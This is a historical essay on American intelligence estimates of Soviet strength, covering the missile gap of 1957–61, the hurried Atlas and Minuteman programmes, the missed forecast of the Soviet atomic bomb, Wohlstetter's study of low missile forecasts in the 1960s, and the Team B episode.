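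The administration made its case harder to believe by changing how it measured the threat. In 1959 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no gap, explaining that the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. A week later Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing to find out "why the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". The new method was an improvement, but the suspicion was reasonable, because a forecast of probable strength will usually be lower than an estimate of maximum capacity even if the threat has not changed.

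At the same hearing, Symington pressed Dulles on how many Soviet missiles had failed before launch. Dulles answered that information on failures came from highly sensitive sources. The senators were sceptical, and most Democrats continued to rely on Symington, who had heard mainly the Air Force's figures. The columnist Joseph Alsop promoted the claim that a gap existed. Senator John Kennedy, who had been warning of a gap since 1958, made it a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

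Nobody in the American government knew the truth about the missile gap during the 1960 campaign, so Kennedy could not have learned it from official briefings, as some writers have suggested he did. The August 1960 estimate still forecast 150 Soviet launchers for the following summer. At most, Kennedy could have learned that the forecasts had fallen and that the agencies disagreed.

### Corona and Penkovsky

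The political pressure contributed to one more U-2 flight, on 1 May 1960. Its targets included Plesetsk, in northern Russia, the only place where the Soviets deployed the SS-6. The Soviets shot the aircraft down near Sverdlovsk, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended.

Corona, a secret satellite programme that Eisenhower had approved in February 1958, replaced the U-2 flights. After many failures, the programme returned its first film in August 1960. That mission produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together, but the photographs were less sharp and gave no direct evidence about ICBM deployment. A second successful mission in December photographed Plesetsk, but in June 1961 the agencies still could not confirm a launch site outside the test range.

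Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, offered his services to the CIA and the British, and first met their officers in April 1961. According to a CIA report of 16 May, Penkovsky described the missile gap as a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a great ICBM force when it hardly existed. He also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles.

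Three weeks later the agencies cut their main forecast for mid-1961 from 150 launchers to between 50 and 100. Penkovsky probably helped, but the timing does not prove he was decisive. According to the CIA briefing notes, by 8 May the agencies were already re-examining their evidence and thought they might revise their figures. They had also learned of a new Soviet missile after a rocket exploded at Tyuratam in October 1960, killing or injuring hundreds of people. Over the following months, analysts worked out that the rocket was a smaller ICBM on its first test, with fuel that crews could store in the missile. This made it easier to believe that the Soviets had skipped the SS-6. Parkinson and Potter conclude that Penkovsky's word alone was not enough to close the gap.

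Better satellite photographs changed the estimate much faster. Those taken in June and July 1961 revealed two ICBM complexes. Analysts could compare these complexes with the launch pads at the test range, and could also rule out many suspected sites. By September, according to the State Department's text, the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where deployment was most likely. On 21 September they put the force at 10 to 25 launchers. This was 13 months after the first Corona photographs, but at most about 16 weeks after the ones that settled the question.

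With that evidence, the agencies' forecasts also improved. In September 1961 they expected 75 to 125 launchers in mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. The Air Force dissented again and forecast about 250.

The news leaked almost at once. On 25 September, Alsop reported in the Washington Post that officials had cut their maximum estimate from about 200 ICBMs to well under 50. In the spring of 1963, President Kennedy was still trying to find out what had happened and asked his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, for a history of the missile gap.

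### Whether the estimates caused the crisis

The CIA's own answer was Stoertz's talking paper of November 1968, prepared for possible use with the incoming Nixon administration. He accepted that the estimates had "grossly overestimated" the Soviet force, but maintained that they had "contributed to" the missile gap crisis and "did not cause it". He blamed the Soviet successes of 1957, which had influenced politicians and the public as much as the estimators, and public comparisons between forecasts of Soviet forces and American plans. He pointed out that the intelligence agencies had not made such comparisons or published their estimates.

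Stoertz had reason to defend the estimates, since he had served on the staff that produced them. But he was right that Sputnik had alarmed Americans two months before the December 1957 estimate. Symington and the Air Force would have pressed for more missiles even without the estimate.

Stoertz's point about comparisons is less convincing. The gap was the difference between American and Soviet missile numbers, and the Soviet number came from the intelligence agencies. He acknowledged that both critics and defenders of the administration had used the estimates in public. Without the estimates, Sputnik would still have caused alarm, but it would have been much harder to argue that the Soviet Union would soon have several times as many ICBMs as the United States.

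The estimates also misled people who had no political motive. Kaplan describes how analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, tested their conclusions about the safety of American bombers by assuming an attack with 150 or 250 Soviet missiles. They thought these numbers were cautious because they had read forecasts of 500. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending its estimates to contractors, and almost none of the RAND analysts learned that some agencies now expected far fewer missiles.

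Stoertz attributed the error mainly to a lack of evidence. That explains most of it, since nobody came close to the true figure before 1961. But in August 1960 the Army and Navy had the same evidence as the CIA and forecast a third as many launchers. Their forecast of 50 was still far too high, but it implied little or no gap with the 65 Atlas missiles that the United States had planned for 1961.

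## What the missile gap hurried, and what continued after it was disproved

The United States began most of its missile programmes before anyone spoke of a missile gap. It started to reverse its recent spending cuts in October 1957, two months before the intelligence agencies forecast 500 Soviet ICBMs. The overestimate could therefore have influenced only later decisions, mainly how many missiles to order and how soon to deploy them.

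| Programme | Begun | Speeded up or enlarged | After September 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas ICBM | Top Air Force priority in May 1954 | From 4 planned squadrons to 13 by December 1959 | All 13 in service by the end of 1962, the last retired in 1966 |
| Titan ICBM | 1955, as a backup to Atlas | From 4 planned squadrons to 14, then cut to 12 in March 1961 | Deployment continued |
| Thor and Jupiter | 1955 | Both ordered into production after Sputnik | Last Jupiters entered service in Turkey, all withdrawn in 1963 |
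| Polaris | 1956 | First patrol moved up to 1960 | From 5 submarines in mid-1961 to 41 by 1967 |
| Minuteman ICBM | 1958 | Extra money from Congress in 1958 | From none in service to 1,000 by 1967 |
| Bomber alert | October 1957 | Half the bombers by August 1961 | About 40 per cent in 1967 |

### Programmes older than the alarm

The Air Force gave Atlas its highest development priority in May 1954, according to the official history by Neufeld (1990). Trevor Gardner, the civilian official who pushed hardest for it, was worried about the Soviet hydrogen test of August 1953 and reports that the Soviet Union led in long-range missiles. His worry about the lead was justified, as the Soviets flew an ICBM in August 1957 and Atlas did not fly successfully until 17 December, according to the U.S. Space Force.

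The other early missiles followed from Atlas. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 443d NSC Meeting* traces Titan to backup programmes for Atlas components in early 1955. Thor and Jupiter, two intermediate-range missiles that had to be based on allied territory to reach the Soviet Union, came from advice that a shorter-range weapon would be ready sooner. The budget for ICBM research and development rose from $161 million in 1955 to $1.3 billion in 1957, according to Air Force Global Strike Command. In *The USAF Ballistic Missile Program*, Schriever (1957) called the work he directed the country's largest peacetime military development programme so far.

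The Eisenhower administration then tried to save money. In November 1956 it dropped four planned Atlas squadrons, leaving four Atlas and four Titan squadrons to be deployed by March 1961 (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years' Highlights of the USAF Missile Program*). In the summer of 1957 Defense Secretary Wilson cut contractors' overtime and suspended production plans for Thor and Jupiter.

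On 5 October, the day after Sputnik, Wilson approved a plan for four Atlas squadrons by October 1961 and four Titan squadrons a year later. Even this was slower than the plan of November 1956, so Sputnik at first undid only part of the cuts. The large increase came over the next two years. According to Neufeld, by December 1959 the Air Force planned 13 Atlas squadrons, and its planners had weighed how different deployment dates would affect the missile gap. This is some of the clearest evidence that belief in the gap influenced the programme, though budgets limited many of the planners' choices.

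The alarm also saved a duplicate missile programme. Wilson had meant to choose between Thor and Jupiter, but after Sputnik the Pentagon ordered four squadrons of each. The Air Force wanted to cancel Jupiter and buy more Thors, but Wilson's successor, Neil McElroy, refused, which Neufeld attributes to politics. Thor was operational in Britain by June 1959, three and a half years after the programme began, when new weapons usually took eight to ten years (Air & Space Forces Magazine). Jupiters went to Italy and Turkey. In the spring of 1961 President Kennedy's advisers considered cancelling the Turkish deployment but feared this would look weak after Khrushchev's threats over Berlin, a concern that better missile counts would not have resolved.

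The Navy began Polaris, a missile that submarines could fire from under water, in 1956. After Sputnik, the Navy brought the first submarine forward from 1963 to 1960 and accepted a shorter range for the missile to meet that date. Minuteman was the only missile in the group to begin after Sputnik. It burned solid fuel, so crews could keep it ready to fire. In 1958 Congress raised Minuteman's first large appropriation from $50 million to $140 million, but the Pentagon's missile director cut the programme back that September, when forecasts of Soviet missiles were near their height.

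### The Gaither report

A panel of outside experts gave Eisenhower a plan for a much bigger response on 7 November 1957. He had asked for a study of shelters against nuclear attack. The panel, known by the name of its first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither, extended the study to the whole of nuclear deterrence. The Security Resources Panel (1957), to use its official title, warned that by 1959 Soviet ICBMs might be able to destroy almost all American bombers on the ground. Its main recommendations were to:

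- keep enough bombers, possibly 500, ready to take off within the warning time
- raise the first ICBM force from 80 missiles to 600, and the intermediate-range force from 60 to 240
- hurry Polaris and build protected bases for the ICBMs
- build fallout shelters across the country

The panel estimated that the military measures it valued most would cost $19 billion over five years, and that protecting civilians would cost $25 billion. The whole defence budget was then $38 billion a year. The panel wrote a month before the 500-missile estimate, so it cannot have relied on that figure. It used earlier intelligence forecasts, and complained that there were "too few solid facts" about what the Soviet Union could do.

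Eisenhower declined the most expensive part, the shelters. His advisers debated them on 16 January 1958, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council*. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thought building them would weaken the country's offensive spirit and frighten its allies. Vice President Nixon doubted that the country could survive 40 million deaths any better than 60 million. The council agreed not to start the programme and to concentrate on retaliatory forces and air defence, noting that cost was only one of its reasons.

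The council asked for further reports on missiles. It was then planning 130 first-generation ICBMs, far fewer than the panel's 600. At the same meeting, Allen Dulles of the CIA reported that the Soviets had not tested an ICBM since early September. Eisenhower guessed that they were having trouble, because in his experience armies tested a weapon more often as it matured. He had no proof, but his guess was closer to the truth than the forecast his agencies had made five weeks earlier.

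The Joint Committee on Defense Production (1976) ranked the report among the documents that most influenced American strategic thinking. The report had less effect on the arsenal while Eisenhower was in office. He adopted the cheaper measures, such as the bomber alert, which had begun a few days before Sputnik, but never approved anything close to 600 first-generation ICBMs.

### Deploying Atlas before it worked

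Atlas offers the best evidence of the harm haste did. Engineers would normally test a missile, correct its faults, and only then build bases and train crews. The Air Force did all of this at once, a method it called *concurrency*, so a fault found late in testing might already exist in dozens of finished missiles and launch sites. The Air Force knew the risk, and in the mid-1950s General Thomas White, then its vice chief of staff, accepted that the first ICBMs would probably have "certain marginal technical features".

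Atlas missiles were still failing as the first bases neared completion. Five in a row exploded at Cape Canaveral, the last of them six months before the missile was due to enter service (Air & Space Forces Magazine). The Atlas D, the first model meant for combat, failed three times in a row in the spring of 1959 before flying successfully on 28 July, according to the National Park Service's *Atlas ICBM*. The Air Force had finished its first operational launch complex, at Vandenberg in California, months before the model was proven. FAS's *The 6555th, Chapter III, Section 5*, attributes this hurry to continued pressure from the apparent missile gap. Three missiles went on duty at Vandenberg on 31 October.

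The crews, like the missiles, were not ready. In September 1960 the Air Force judged that its own men could take over from the contractor's staff who had trained them. The San Diego Air and Space Museum's *Operational Readiness, Brief Deployment Then Stand-Down* recounts that the first five launches they directed all failed, and that investigators concluded the crews were nowhere near ready. The Air Force then spent most of a year, until August 1961, rewriting procedures and retraining every unit. General Schriever declared the retraining a success after five good launches in a row, the last two without the contractor's help.

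Five launches are a weak test, because a missile that works 70 per cent of the time has about a one in six chance of succeeding in all five (0.7⁵ is 0.17). Its chance is better if the testers can keep trying until they get five successes in a row. Engineers understood the problem at the time. A paper in the *6th Joint Military-Industry Guided Missile Reliability Symposium* (1960) gave the example of ten realistic firings, half of them successful. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the true success rate could then be anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent. So for much of the time that Americans feared a missile gap, their own commanders had only a rough idea of how many Atlas missiles would work.

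The danger of Atlas came from its fuel, not from its low reliability, which only made it a worse weapon. Crews could not store liquid oxygen in the missile, so before each launch they had to pump in about 18,600 gallons of it in under five minutes, beside a tank of kerosene, when a spark could set off an explosion. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, explosions during fuelling destroyed four Atlas silos. The explosions happened in 1963 and 1964, well after the agencies had corrected their estimates.

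It is hard to say whether a slower programme would have lost fewer silos, since any missile that used liquid oxygen carried the same hazard, but it might have built fewer of these missiles. The Soviets barely deployed their first ICBM, whereas the United States deployed 13 Atlas squadrons and began to retire them in 1964, less than two years after the last became operational.

The overestimate was only partly to blame. The Air Force chose concurrency in the mid-1950s, when it rightly feared that the Soviets were ahead in development. Sputnik and the Soviet tests, which were real, restored funding and urgency. The growth from four squadrons to 13 is the part of the buildup that most plausibly depended on the forecasts of hundreds of Soviet missiles. If the agencies had known in 1958 how few ICBMs the Soviets would deploy by 1961, the Air Force could have finished testing Atlas with a handful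 of launchers and relied on its bombers until Minuteman was ready.

The Air Force's defenders disagreed. One investigation, which Neufeld quotes, concluded that the results had justified concurrency, because time was the key to national security and the method "has saved a great deal of time". The method did save time, as the first squadron launched an Atlas in September 1959, ahead of the original target of 1960 to 1962. But the Soviets had so few missiles that the United States had little use for the months it gained.

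### The Minuteman decisions after the correction

Days after the agencies sharply cut their estimate of Soviet missiles in September 1961, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, sent the White House a plan for American nuclear forces up to 1967. The plan, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, put the Soviet force at 25 to 50 launchers and described its growth as "deliberately paced, not a crash program". McNamara nevertheless recommended 900 Minutemen in silos, 100 on mobile launchers and 656 Polaris missiles by mid-1967.

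He recommended fewer missiles than the Air Force wanted. It had asked for 2,300 Minutemen in silos and 300 mobile ones, which together with the Navy's proposals would have cost about $10 billion more than his plan over five years. His main objection was that the extra missiles would achieve little. In his middle case for 1967, either his force or the larger one could absorb a Soviet attack and still destroy 79 per cent of the industrial floor space in the largest Soviet cities.

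McNamara arrived at such a large force partly by counting targets. His list for 1967 had between 1,350 and 2,200, including 450 to 1,300 Soviet ICBM sites. Most of those sites did not exist yet, so the number rested on a forecast of Soviet plans. McNamara acknowledged that those plans would depend on what the United States built. As a further hedge, he was expanding production capacity to more than 60 Minutemen a month.

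Other reasons for the buildup had never depended on the gap. A Pentagon study team told McNamara in January 1961 that the United States should be able to keep a strong retaliatory force even against threats "larger by far than any indicated by intelligence estimates" (Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*). McNamara later recalled that within about four weeks of taking office he had concluded that any gap favoured the United States, which had some 6,000 strategic warheads to about 300 Soviet ones (WGBH's interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*). He still put great emphasis on Minuteman and Polaris because missiles were fast and nobody had a defence against them.

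Atlas continued as well. The Air Force had 36 operational Atlas missiles in mid-1961 and planned 135 by mid-1963, so nearly three quarters of the planned force had yet to enter service. In March 1961, McNamara had asked the services about retiring Atlas, but many bases were already under construction.

The administration settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles at the end of 1964. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* in San Francisco, McNamara (1967) said that a planner had to assume "a worst plausible case". He recalled that in 1961 the Soviet Union had very few ICBMs but could build many more, though there was no evidence that it meant to use that capacity fully. The United States built up Minuteman and Polaris to insure against that possibility. He admitted that it would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

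That agrees with his 1961 memorandum about the hedge but leaves out some of his other reasons. He also wanted to be able to strike Soviet military targets after an attack, and he told Kennedy that the United States had "no intention" of letting itself be seriously outnumbered. Better intelligence would probably have reduced the force, though by less than the speech implies.

The Manhattan Project had shown earlier that a programme can outlast the fear that started it. American and British scientists began work on an atomic bomb largely because they thought Germany might build one first. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, an Allied team that searched for evidence of German nuclear research, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to having a bomb. The project did not slow down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left once he learned that the Germans had given up, but almost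 all his colleagues stayed, and the United States used two bombs against Japan in August 1945. By late 1944 the project had a new purpose in the war with Japan, and enormous sums had already been spent on it. The missile programmes also had other purposes by 1961, and they had a stronger reason to continue than the Manhattan Project did, because the Soviet Union remained a real nuclear rival.

### Telling Khrushchev that the Americans knew

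While the correction stayed secret, Khrushchev could keep using his imaginary missiles to press the West over Berlin. The administration decided to tell him that it knew. On 21 October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, told businessmen in Virginia that the American forces left after a Soviet surprise attack would be at least as strong as the forces the Soviets could use in that attack. Bird and Bird credit the new estimate with exposing Khrushchev's deception just as the Berlin crisis was reaching its peak. But the speech cannot explain his most important retreat, because he had dropped his year-end deadline for a Berlin settlement four days earlier.

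Historians still argue over whether the speech helped cause the Cuban missile crisis. Once the Americans had publicly announced that they knew how weak Khrushchev's long-range force was, he could no longer bluff, and putting some of his many medium-range missiles in Cuba was a quick way to make part of the threat real.

Gilpatric's speech was probably one cause among several. Khrushchev had always known how few ICBMs he had, and he decided to put missiles in Cuba about seven months after the speech, in the spring of 1962. In his memoirs he said he mainly wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, though he mentioned the balance of power as well. He also resented the Jupiter missiles in Turkey, which Kennedy secretly promised to remove as part of the settlement. Soviet inferiority would have troubled Khrushchev even if Gilpatric had said nothing, and the American build-up was making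 it worse.

### Whether the haste was worth its price

The best defence of the haste is that it produced forces that could survive an attack. In the late 1950s American bombers sat on a limited number of bases, and a fairly small missile force might have destroyed most of the bombers. Wohlstetter argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence depends on the weapons left after an enemy strikes first, so a large arsenal can still be a weak deterrent. McNamara likewise wrote to Kennedy that the United States could have three times as many ICBMs as the Soviets and still be inadequately protected if the American missiles were exposed and close together.

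Survivable weapons also make accidental war less likely. A commander who expects to lose his bombers within minutes has to launch them on warning, and the warning may be false, whereas the crew of a Polaris submarine can wait. On this view, some of the hurried programmes reduced the risk of accidental war, and the United States would probably have needed such forces within a few years anyway, since the Soviets had 91 ICBM launchers in mid-1963.

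This is a good argument for Polaris and for Minuteman silos, but it does not justify the rest of the buildup. The first Atlas missiles stood above ground, and the Thors and Jupiters stood on exposed sites within reach of Soviet medium-range missiles, so a government would have had to fire them early or risk losing them. The argument also does not explain why the United States needed 1,000 Minutemen, since survival depends much more on how a force is based than on its size.

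The bomber alert is harder to judge. Soviet bombers were real, and getting aircraft off the ground quickly was an inexpensive way to protect against them. But the Air Force also kept some bombers in the air with hydrogen bombs on board. Two of these planes crashed and scattered plutonium, one in Spain in 1966 and the other in Greenland in 1968. The Air Force ended the flights only after the second crash, more than six years after the missile gap was disproved.

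## When the estimates were too low: from the Soviet atomic bomb to Team B

American intelligence agencies sometimes underestimated the Soviet Union. They expected the first Soviet atomic bomb about four years later than it came, and through most of the 1960s official forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were too low. These cases are the best historical argument against assuming that every alarming estimate of a rival is exaggerated. Underestimates could also cause haste, because the truth then came as a shock.

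### The Soviet atomic bomb

In October 1946 American analysts judged that the Soviet Union would probably develop an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) recounts that further work made the forecast more precise but less accurate. By July 1948 the CIA thought the earliest possible date was mid-1950 and the most probable was mid-1953. It repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, and the Soviets tested a bomb five days later. According to the National Security Archive, CIA analysts gave the mid-1953 date again three days before President Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September.

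The forecast depended mainly on uranium. The best American ore was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 per cent. The United States and Britain had also taken control of sources in other countries and restricted exports of equipment. Analysts relied on prewar geological surveys to estimate Soviet reserves.

The analysts based their timetable on the Manhattan Project. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviets had at best a small experimental reactor, a stage the United States had reached in December 1942. The Americans had tested their first bomb two years and seven months after that, so the analysts named January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviets tested one in August 1949, about five months before that date and much longer before the date the analysts considered most probable.

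The analysts had good evidence that the Soviet programme was larger than they thought. In early 1947, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only use for that much pure calcium was making uranium metal, and each month's shipment was enough for up to 60 tons. The analysts saw that this implied two large plutonium reactors, but they decided that the Soviets lacked the ore to supply them. In fact, the Soviets were already mining deposits in the Urals that Western intelligence did not know about.

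In both 1947 and the missile gap, analysts trusted a theory of what the Soviets must be doing over the evidence they had collected. When they could not find uranium ore in 1947, they assumed there was none, but during the missile gap they assumed that the launch sites they could not find were hidden.

The American timetable was also a poor guide because the Soviets were building something the United States had already built. They knew a bomb would work, they could read what the United States had published about its own project, and they had spies inside it. As late as 1950 the CIA believed that the spying had not helped them.

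### What the surprise hurried

According to *JOE-1* (2009), Soviet leaders wanted to keep their atomic test secret because they thought news of it might make the Americans hurry. They did not know that the United States could detect it. Khrushchev later exaggerated his missile force, but Stalin had more to gain from hiding his bomb.

The United States did hurry after the Soviet test. On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead, although the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, under Robert Oppenheimer, had recommended three months earlier against a crash programme. On the same day he commissioned the policy review that became NSC 68. The Soviet test is the most likely reason for the timing, because physicists had been studying a hydrogen bomb since the war without much political support. The test was probably not the only cause of the wider nuclear build-up,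 because the military had already asked for more atomic bombs.

The rush to build a hydrogen bomb is hard to call needless, because the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon only nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb test in November 1952. The timing was a second shock to the Americans, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. The Soviet device was much less powerful, so a somewhat slower American programme might still have stayed ahead, but Truman could not have known this in 1950.

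There is little evidence on whether the hurry reduced safety. In the programme's worst accident, the Castle Bravo test of March 1954, the bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force and spread fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Its designers had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. They might have caught the error with more time, but it was a mistake about physics, and they could have missed it on a longer schedule too.

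### The low missile forecasts of the 1960s

After September 1961 the agencies forecast the next two years well but did much worse at longer range. In October 1963, in the State Department's text, they expected 400 to 700 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1969 and saw no sign that Moscow was trying to match American numbers. They held this view because Soviet deployment had stalled in 1962, the economy was under strain, and Khrushchev seemed to want more money for civilian needs. But by mid-1969 the Soviet Union had about 1,000 launchers.

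Albert Wohlstetter, who had written *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, set out to measure such errors. He published his results in two *Foreign Policy* articles in 1974, and restated them with answers to his critics in *Racing Forward?* (1976). He disputed the popular belief that the United States regularly overestimated Soviet forces, armed itself against the imaginary threat and so drove the arms race.

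Wohlstetter collected the long-term forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that Secretaries of Defense gave Congress each year from 1962 to 1972. He chose them because they were specific enough to check and because the Secretaries used them to justify their budgets. Most gave a range. Of 51 forecasts:

- the low end never exceeded the actual number
- the midpoint exceeded it twice
- the high end reached it nine times

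Michael Nacht, one of Wohlstetter's critics, replied that the forecasts had improved over the decade. Wohlstetter answered with the example of a forecaster who predicts every year that a rival will add 10 launchers, when the rival actually adds 100. In the first year, the forecast is 10 against an actual total of 100. At the start of the tenth year the rival already has 900, so the forecast is 910 against an actual total of 1,000, which looks 91 per cent right. The forecast seems to improve only because it includes more launchers already known to exist, while the forecaster still underestimates each year's additions by 90.

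Wohlstetter therefore left out launchers already finished or under construction, and compared how many more the Secretaries expected the Soviets to add with how many they did add. On average, the ICBM forecasts predicted only about a third of the launchers the Soviets added, and the forecasts got worse over time. Between the autumns of 1966 and 1967 the Soviets added 380 silos. McNamara then told Congress that growth would continue at "a considerably slower rate", but the rate he gave was again far too low.

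The missile gap helps explain these errors. In January 1964 McNamara reminded Congress that three earlier forecasts of how many ICBMs the Soviets would have in mid-1963 had all been much too high, and asked it to bear this in mind when considering his new figures. The midpoint of his new forecast for 1967 was about 120 silos too low. Wohlstetter noted that McNamara had not mentioned the missile gap in his previous two annual reports, and thought he brought it up in 1964 to resist the armed services' demands for money.

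Even the Air Force, which had given the highest figures during the missile gap, gradually moved toward the official forecasts. Its own were still well above them in 1962 and 1963, but by 1964 even the high end of its longer-range forecasts was too low. High forecasts had become disreputable just when they would have been most accurate, and in the autumn of 1967 the Air Force accepted the official forecast with one condition about multiple warheads.

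Wohlstetter blamed the low estimates partly on a habit of attributing American strategic ideas to Soviet leaders. Many American officials believed a couple of hundred missiles aimed at cities were enough to deter an attack, and they assumed Moscow would stop at that number. He did not think embarrassment over the missile gap could explain errors that grew as the evidence against them accumulated.

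### What Wohlstetter's critics said

Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone objected that Wohlstetter was attacking a straw man, since no serious analyst believed that the United States invariably overestimated. Wohlstetter replied by quoting Stone's own statement that the Defense Department "invariably exaggerates the Soviet threat". That quotation supported his case, but some of the other people he quoted had made more moderate claims.

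A more serious criticism is that Wohlstetter counted only missiles and bombers. In Arms Control Today's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019), Paul S. Warnke points out that American officials regularly overestimated the accuracy of Soviet ICBMs and the progress of Soviet multiple warheads in the same years. The United States also pulled far ahead in the number of warheads when it began putting several on each missile in the early 1970s. Warnke is the grandson of Paul C. Warnke, an arms control advocate who debated Wohlstetter in *Foreign Policy*. In the same exchange, Gregory Jones, who produced many of the original figures, defends the study as an attempt to give policymakers facts.

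The 51 forecasts are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. They came from one office, drew on much the same intelligence and covered overlapping years, so a single misreading of Soviet aims would make nearly all of them wrong in the same direction. The period Wohlstetter studied began just after the missile gap, and a study that started in 1957 would have found large errors in both directions.

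Wohlstetter's main finding holds despite these criticisms. For about a decade, the United States underestimated how many missiles the Soviets would build. But this does not show that Americans underrated Soviet military power as a whole, because they could underestimate the number of missiles while overestimating what each could do. Wohlstetter found a similar mix of errors in the missile gap itself, when the agencies overestimated the number of Soviet ICBMs but underestimated the number of shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe by roughly as many.

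The low forecasts seem to have done little harm. The Soviets overtook the United States in missile numbers after it stopped at 1,000 Minuteman missiles, but American submarines could still retaliate after any attack. The Soviet build-up does count against the assumption that a rival will slow down if its competitor does. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank that favours strong nuclear forces, argues that American inaction was sometimes followed by Soviet action.

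### Team B

By the mid-1970s, some of President Ford's advisers believed that the intelligence agencies were still underestimating the Soviet Union. In August 1975, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders who reviewed intelligence work, proposed that a second set of analysts examine the same evidence. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, put off the exercise, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it in 1976. This account is from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978).

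The exercise had three outside teams. Two studied technical questions and worked fairly well with the government's analysts. The third, which became famous as Team B, studied Soviet objectives. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led it, and its advisers included Paul Nitze, who had helped write both NSC 68 and the Gaither report.

Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) states that the panel's members were chosen because they took a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. They had at most twelve weeks for the work. They argued that the agencies relied too much on photographs and intercepted signals and too little on what Soviet leaders and military writers said about their aims. They also accused the agencies of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. They believed that the Soviets wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear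 war, and that the danger might peak between 1980 and 1983.

The panel's criticism of past estimates was often sound. The panel quoted the 1964 estimate, in which the agencies ruled out a Soviet attempt to match American missile numbers, and traced how they kept revising their view of Soviet aims as the launchers multiplied. Wohlstetter had measured much the same record.

Team B's own reasoning was weakest when evidence was missing. The intelligence agencies had concluded that the Soviets had little chance of finding American missile submarines in the open ocean within ten years. Team B knew that the Soviets had spent heavily on detecting submarines by means other than sound, and could not easily explain why no working system had appeared. It suggested that "the Soviets have, in fact, deployed some operational non-acoustic systems" without the Americans noticing. The panel offered this only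 as a possibility, and it was reasonable not to rule out a Soviet breakthrough. But failed research would explain the missing system equally well. No evidence has since emerged that the Soviets could track American missile submarines across the open ocean.

Team B's forecast for the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber, is easier to check. The agencies thought the aircraft was meant mainly for targets in Europe and China. Team B argued that it could also reach the United States if refuelled in the air, and expected "perhaps 500 aircraft off the line by early 1984". The panel had counted about 20 at two bases, so the Soviets would have had to build more than 60 a year to reach 500.

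The Soviets built far fewer than the panel had estimated. The number usually given for 1984 is about 235. The Space Review puts the total built at almost 500, but production continued until the early 1990s. Arms control may account for part of the error, since the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev promised in 1979 to build no more than 30 a year. The panel had expected agreements to constrain Moscow only where they did not interfere with its military and political goals.

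### The argument over Team B

The Senate committee agreed that outside experts should review the estimates and found some of Team B's criticisms valid. But it objected that the panel represented only one side of the debate and that its conclusions were therefore predetermined. Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the official estimate bleaker.

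Two other senators on the committee defended the panel. Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that if the purpose was to learn why past estimates had been too low, it made sense to choose people who had disagreed with them. He suggested that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used analysts who had doubted the missile gap. Malcolm Wallop complained that the committee had judged the panel's procedures without asking whether its conclusions were true. Pipes (1986) made the same complaint about the press in *Team B*, and added that an analyst's motives don't affect whether a factual claim is correct. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still credits the panel with making the CIA more alert to mirror-imaging.

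Wallop was right that accuracy matters most, and Moynihan also proposed judging estimates by how well they predicted events. But Team B does badly by that standard. Garthoff, the former CIA analyst, later concluded that nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the estimates of the time had proved wrong. The agencies had also begun to correct their error before Team B tried to, and the panel itself acknowledged that they had taken "a more realistic view" of the Soviet build-up in the previous two years.

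It is hard to say which American decisions the Team B report hurried. President Carter, who took office weeks after the panel finished, said the United States was still much the stronger power. By the end of the decade, many American strategists feared a "window of vulnerability" in the early 1980s, when Soviet missiles would be able to destroy American silos before new American missiles were ready. Pavel Podvig describes this fear in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) and doubts that the Soviets could have exploited such an advantage. Team B probably helped make the fear respectable, but Pipes thought the panel mostly expressed doubts that were already spreading among experts. The American build-up of the 1980s also followed the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, so the panel's effect on it is uncertain.

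### Why a fixed discount would have failed

After the missile gap, someone might have decided to halve every forecast of Soviet strength. Halving the October 1963 estimate would have given 200 to 350 launchers for mid-1969, when there were about 1,000. A similar discount on Soviet speed in 1949 would have made the expected date of the bomb, which was already too late, even later. Doubling forecasts to correct for the underestimates of the 1960s would also have failed, because Team B's forecast would then have been 1,000 Backfires in 1984.

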